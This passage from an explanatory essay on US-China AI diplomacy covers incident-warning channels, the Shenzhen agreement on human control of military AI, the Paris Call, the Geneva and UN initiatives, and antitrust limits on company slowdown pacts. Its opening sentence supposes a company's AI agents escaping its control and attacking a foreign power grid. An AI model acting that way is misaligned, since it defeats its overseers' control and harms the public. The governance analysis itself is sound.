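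The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents escaped its control and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick warning from Washington would help, although Beijing would be more likely to believe it if officials on both sides already knew each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for building a habit of talking before a crisis happens.

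Trump rejected closer cooperation the day after Xi's visit ended. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. Three days later he met the heads of the big AI companies and again turned down a slowdown and safety cooperation with China (Gillund 2026, *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid*). His objection makes sense for joint research but less for a channel for reporting accidents, since one country can warn another about an accident without explaining how its models work.

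### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. On AI, Xinhua's Russian-language report mentions only a proposal by Xi that the two countries coordinate more, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control.

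The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said more specifically that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He also said both sides had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

These rules differ when an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. The narrower rule allows this because a person launched the operation, but the broader one forbids it because the drones made military decisions alone. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has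 explained how the agreement will work. It would therefore be hard to show that either country had broken it.

The United States had tightened its chip controls days earlier, and Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) found the chip disputes unresolved. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

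### Paris, Geneva and the United Nations

Other governments made three attempts at wider agreement in November.

| | Who is involved | What they agreed or proposed | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Nothing, and there are no deadlines or common risk limits |
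| Geneva decision, 21 November | Governments at a UN arms conference | Experts will draft rules on autonomous weapons within two years | Nothing yet; governments haven't decided whether the rules will be |
| UN proposal, 23 November | Secretary-General António Guterres | Countries should develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Nothing, because it is a request |

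The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A signer that delays a model for testing could therefore lose customers to Google. But Google and Meta had accepted outside auditors under the White House Accord, so they can't object to outside checks in principle. China had also signed the February 2025 Paris summit declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

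Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules. Even a strict treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and it would cover how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it.

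*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports a deadline that António Guterres's successor will have to pursue, since his term ends on 31 December. A secretary-general can't make countries negotiate, and Trump opposes global rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) finds that the UN's AI forum is making progress and that there is broad support for more independent evaluation of AI. But China also wants to build alternative institutions. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

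### Agreements among companies

Even an agreement among American companies faces a legal obstacle, because competition law restricts competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. If OpenAI and Google agreed to release no new models for six months, a court might treat them like two oil companies that had agreed to pump less. The law allows each company to slow down on its own, and both can wait if a law requires it.

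On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement by themselves, but a chief executive who promises to slow down if competitors do the same is close to making them an offer. If the plaintiffs win, American law lets them collect three times their losses.

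Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. A company that warns its competitors about a security flaw doesn't restrict anyone's sales, and American competition authorities said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Agreeing on release dates or a limit on training is legally much riskier.

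*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One reason for caution is that big companies could use an exemption to keep out new competitors. But guidance only tells companies what the authorities are likely to prosecute, so subscribers could still sue. A law that set the same pace for every developer, as Amodei proposed in November, would largely avoid the problem because companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

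### What sceptics and supporters can point to

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing treats safety dialogues as a way to close the gap in capabilities, and cites the 2024 talks as evidence. China's account of those talks did include a complaint about American restrictions on its AI industry. Chip smuggling and disguised distillation are further reasons to doubt that Chinese companies would respect a limit nobody could check. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators are just as suspicious, and think Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage.

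China has offered a lot of talk and some practical cooperation. It agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, and its 2025 plan had already proposed sharing information about threats. It has not publicly offered to limit frontier training, admit foreign inspectors to its data centres or declare its chips. Even the Qiushi essay that warned of human extinction suggested starting with less sensitive subjects. But the United States hasn't offered those things either, so the lack of a Chinese offer doesn't show how China would respond to a serious proposal.

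Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". This is probably the sceptics' best argument, because it doesn't depend on either side acting in bad faith.

Supporters of an agreement can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union competed at least as fiercely as today's rivals and still limited their missiles. Some of Trump's allies also favour deals. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* argues that technical verification would let Washington make agreements with China without "blind trust". The institute is right in principle but optimistic about the technology, much of which doesn't exist yet.

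Proposals for cooperation between the US and China range from limits on AI development to talks about safety. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would constrain China's AI development in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers how the two countries can discuss safety without helping each other. For example, they shouldn't reveal how they try to make models disclose sensitive data, or share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the risks. Talks on those terms wouldn't slow either country down, but they could give each government a better idea of how dangerous the other thinks AI is, which is probably worth knowing, judging by the assurance game.

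### Europe as a host

The European Union can already impose some common rules on American and Chinese AI companies, even though it can't make their governments agree. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to developers from both countries, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice for these models in 2025, but Meta refused.

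ASML's chipmaking machines give Europe some bargaining power too, but the EU has so few frontier AI developers that it can offer little restraint in return for restraint by others. It would also struggle to act as a neutral host, because most of its members are American allies and it is trying to catch up in AI itself. The SALT negotiators met in Helsinki and Vienna, the capitals of two countries that belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact.
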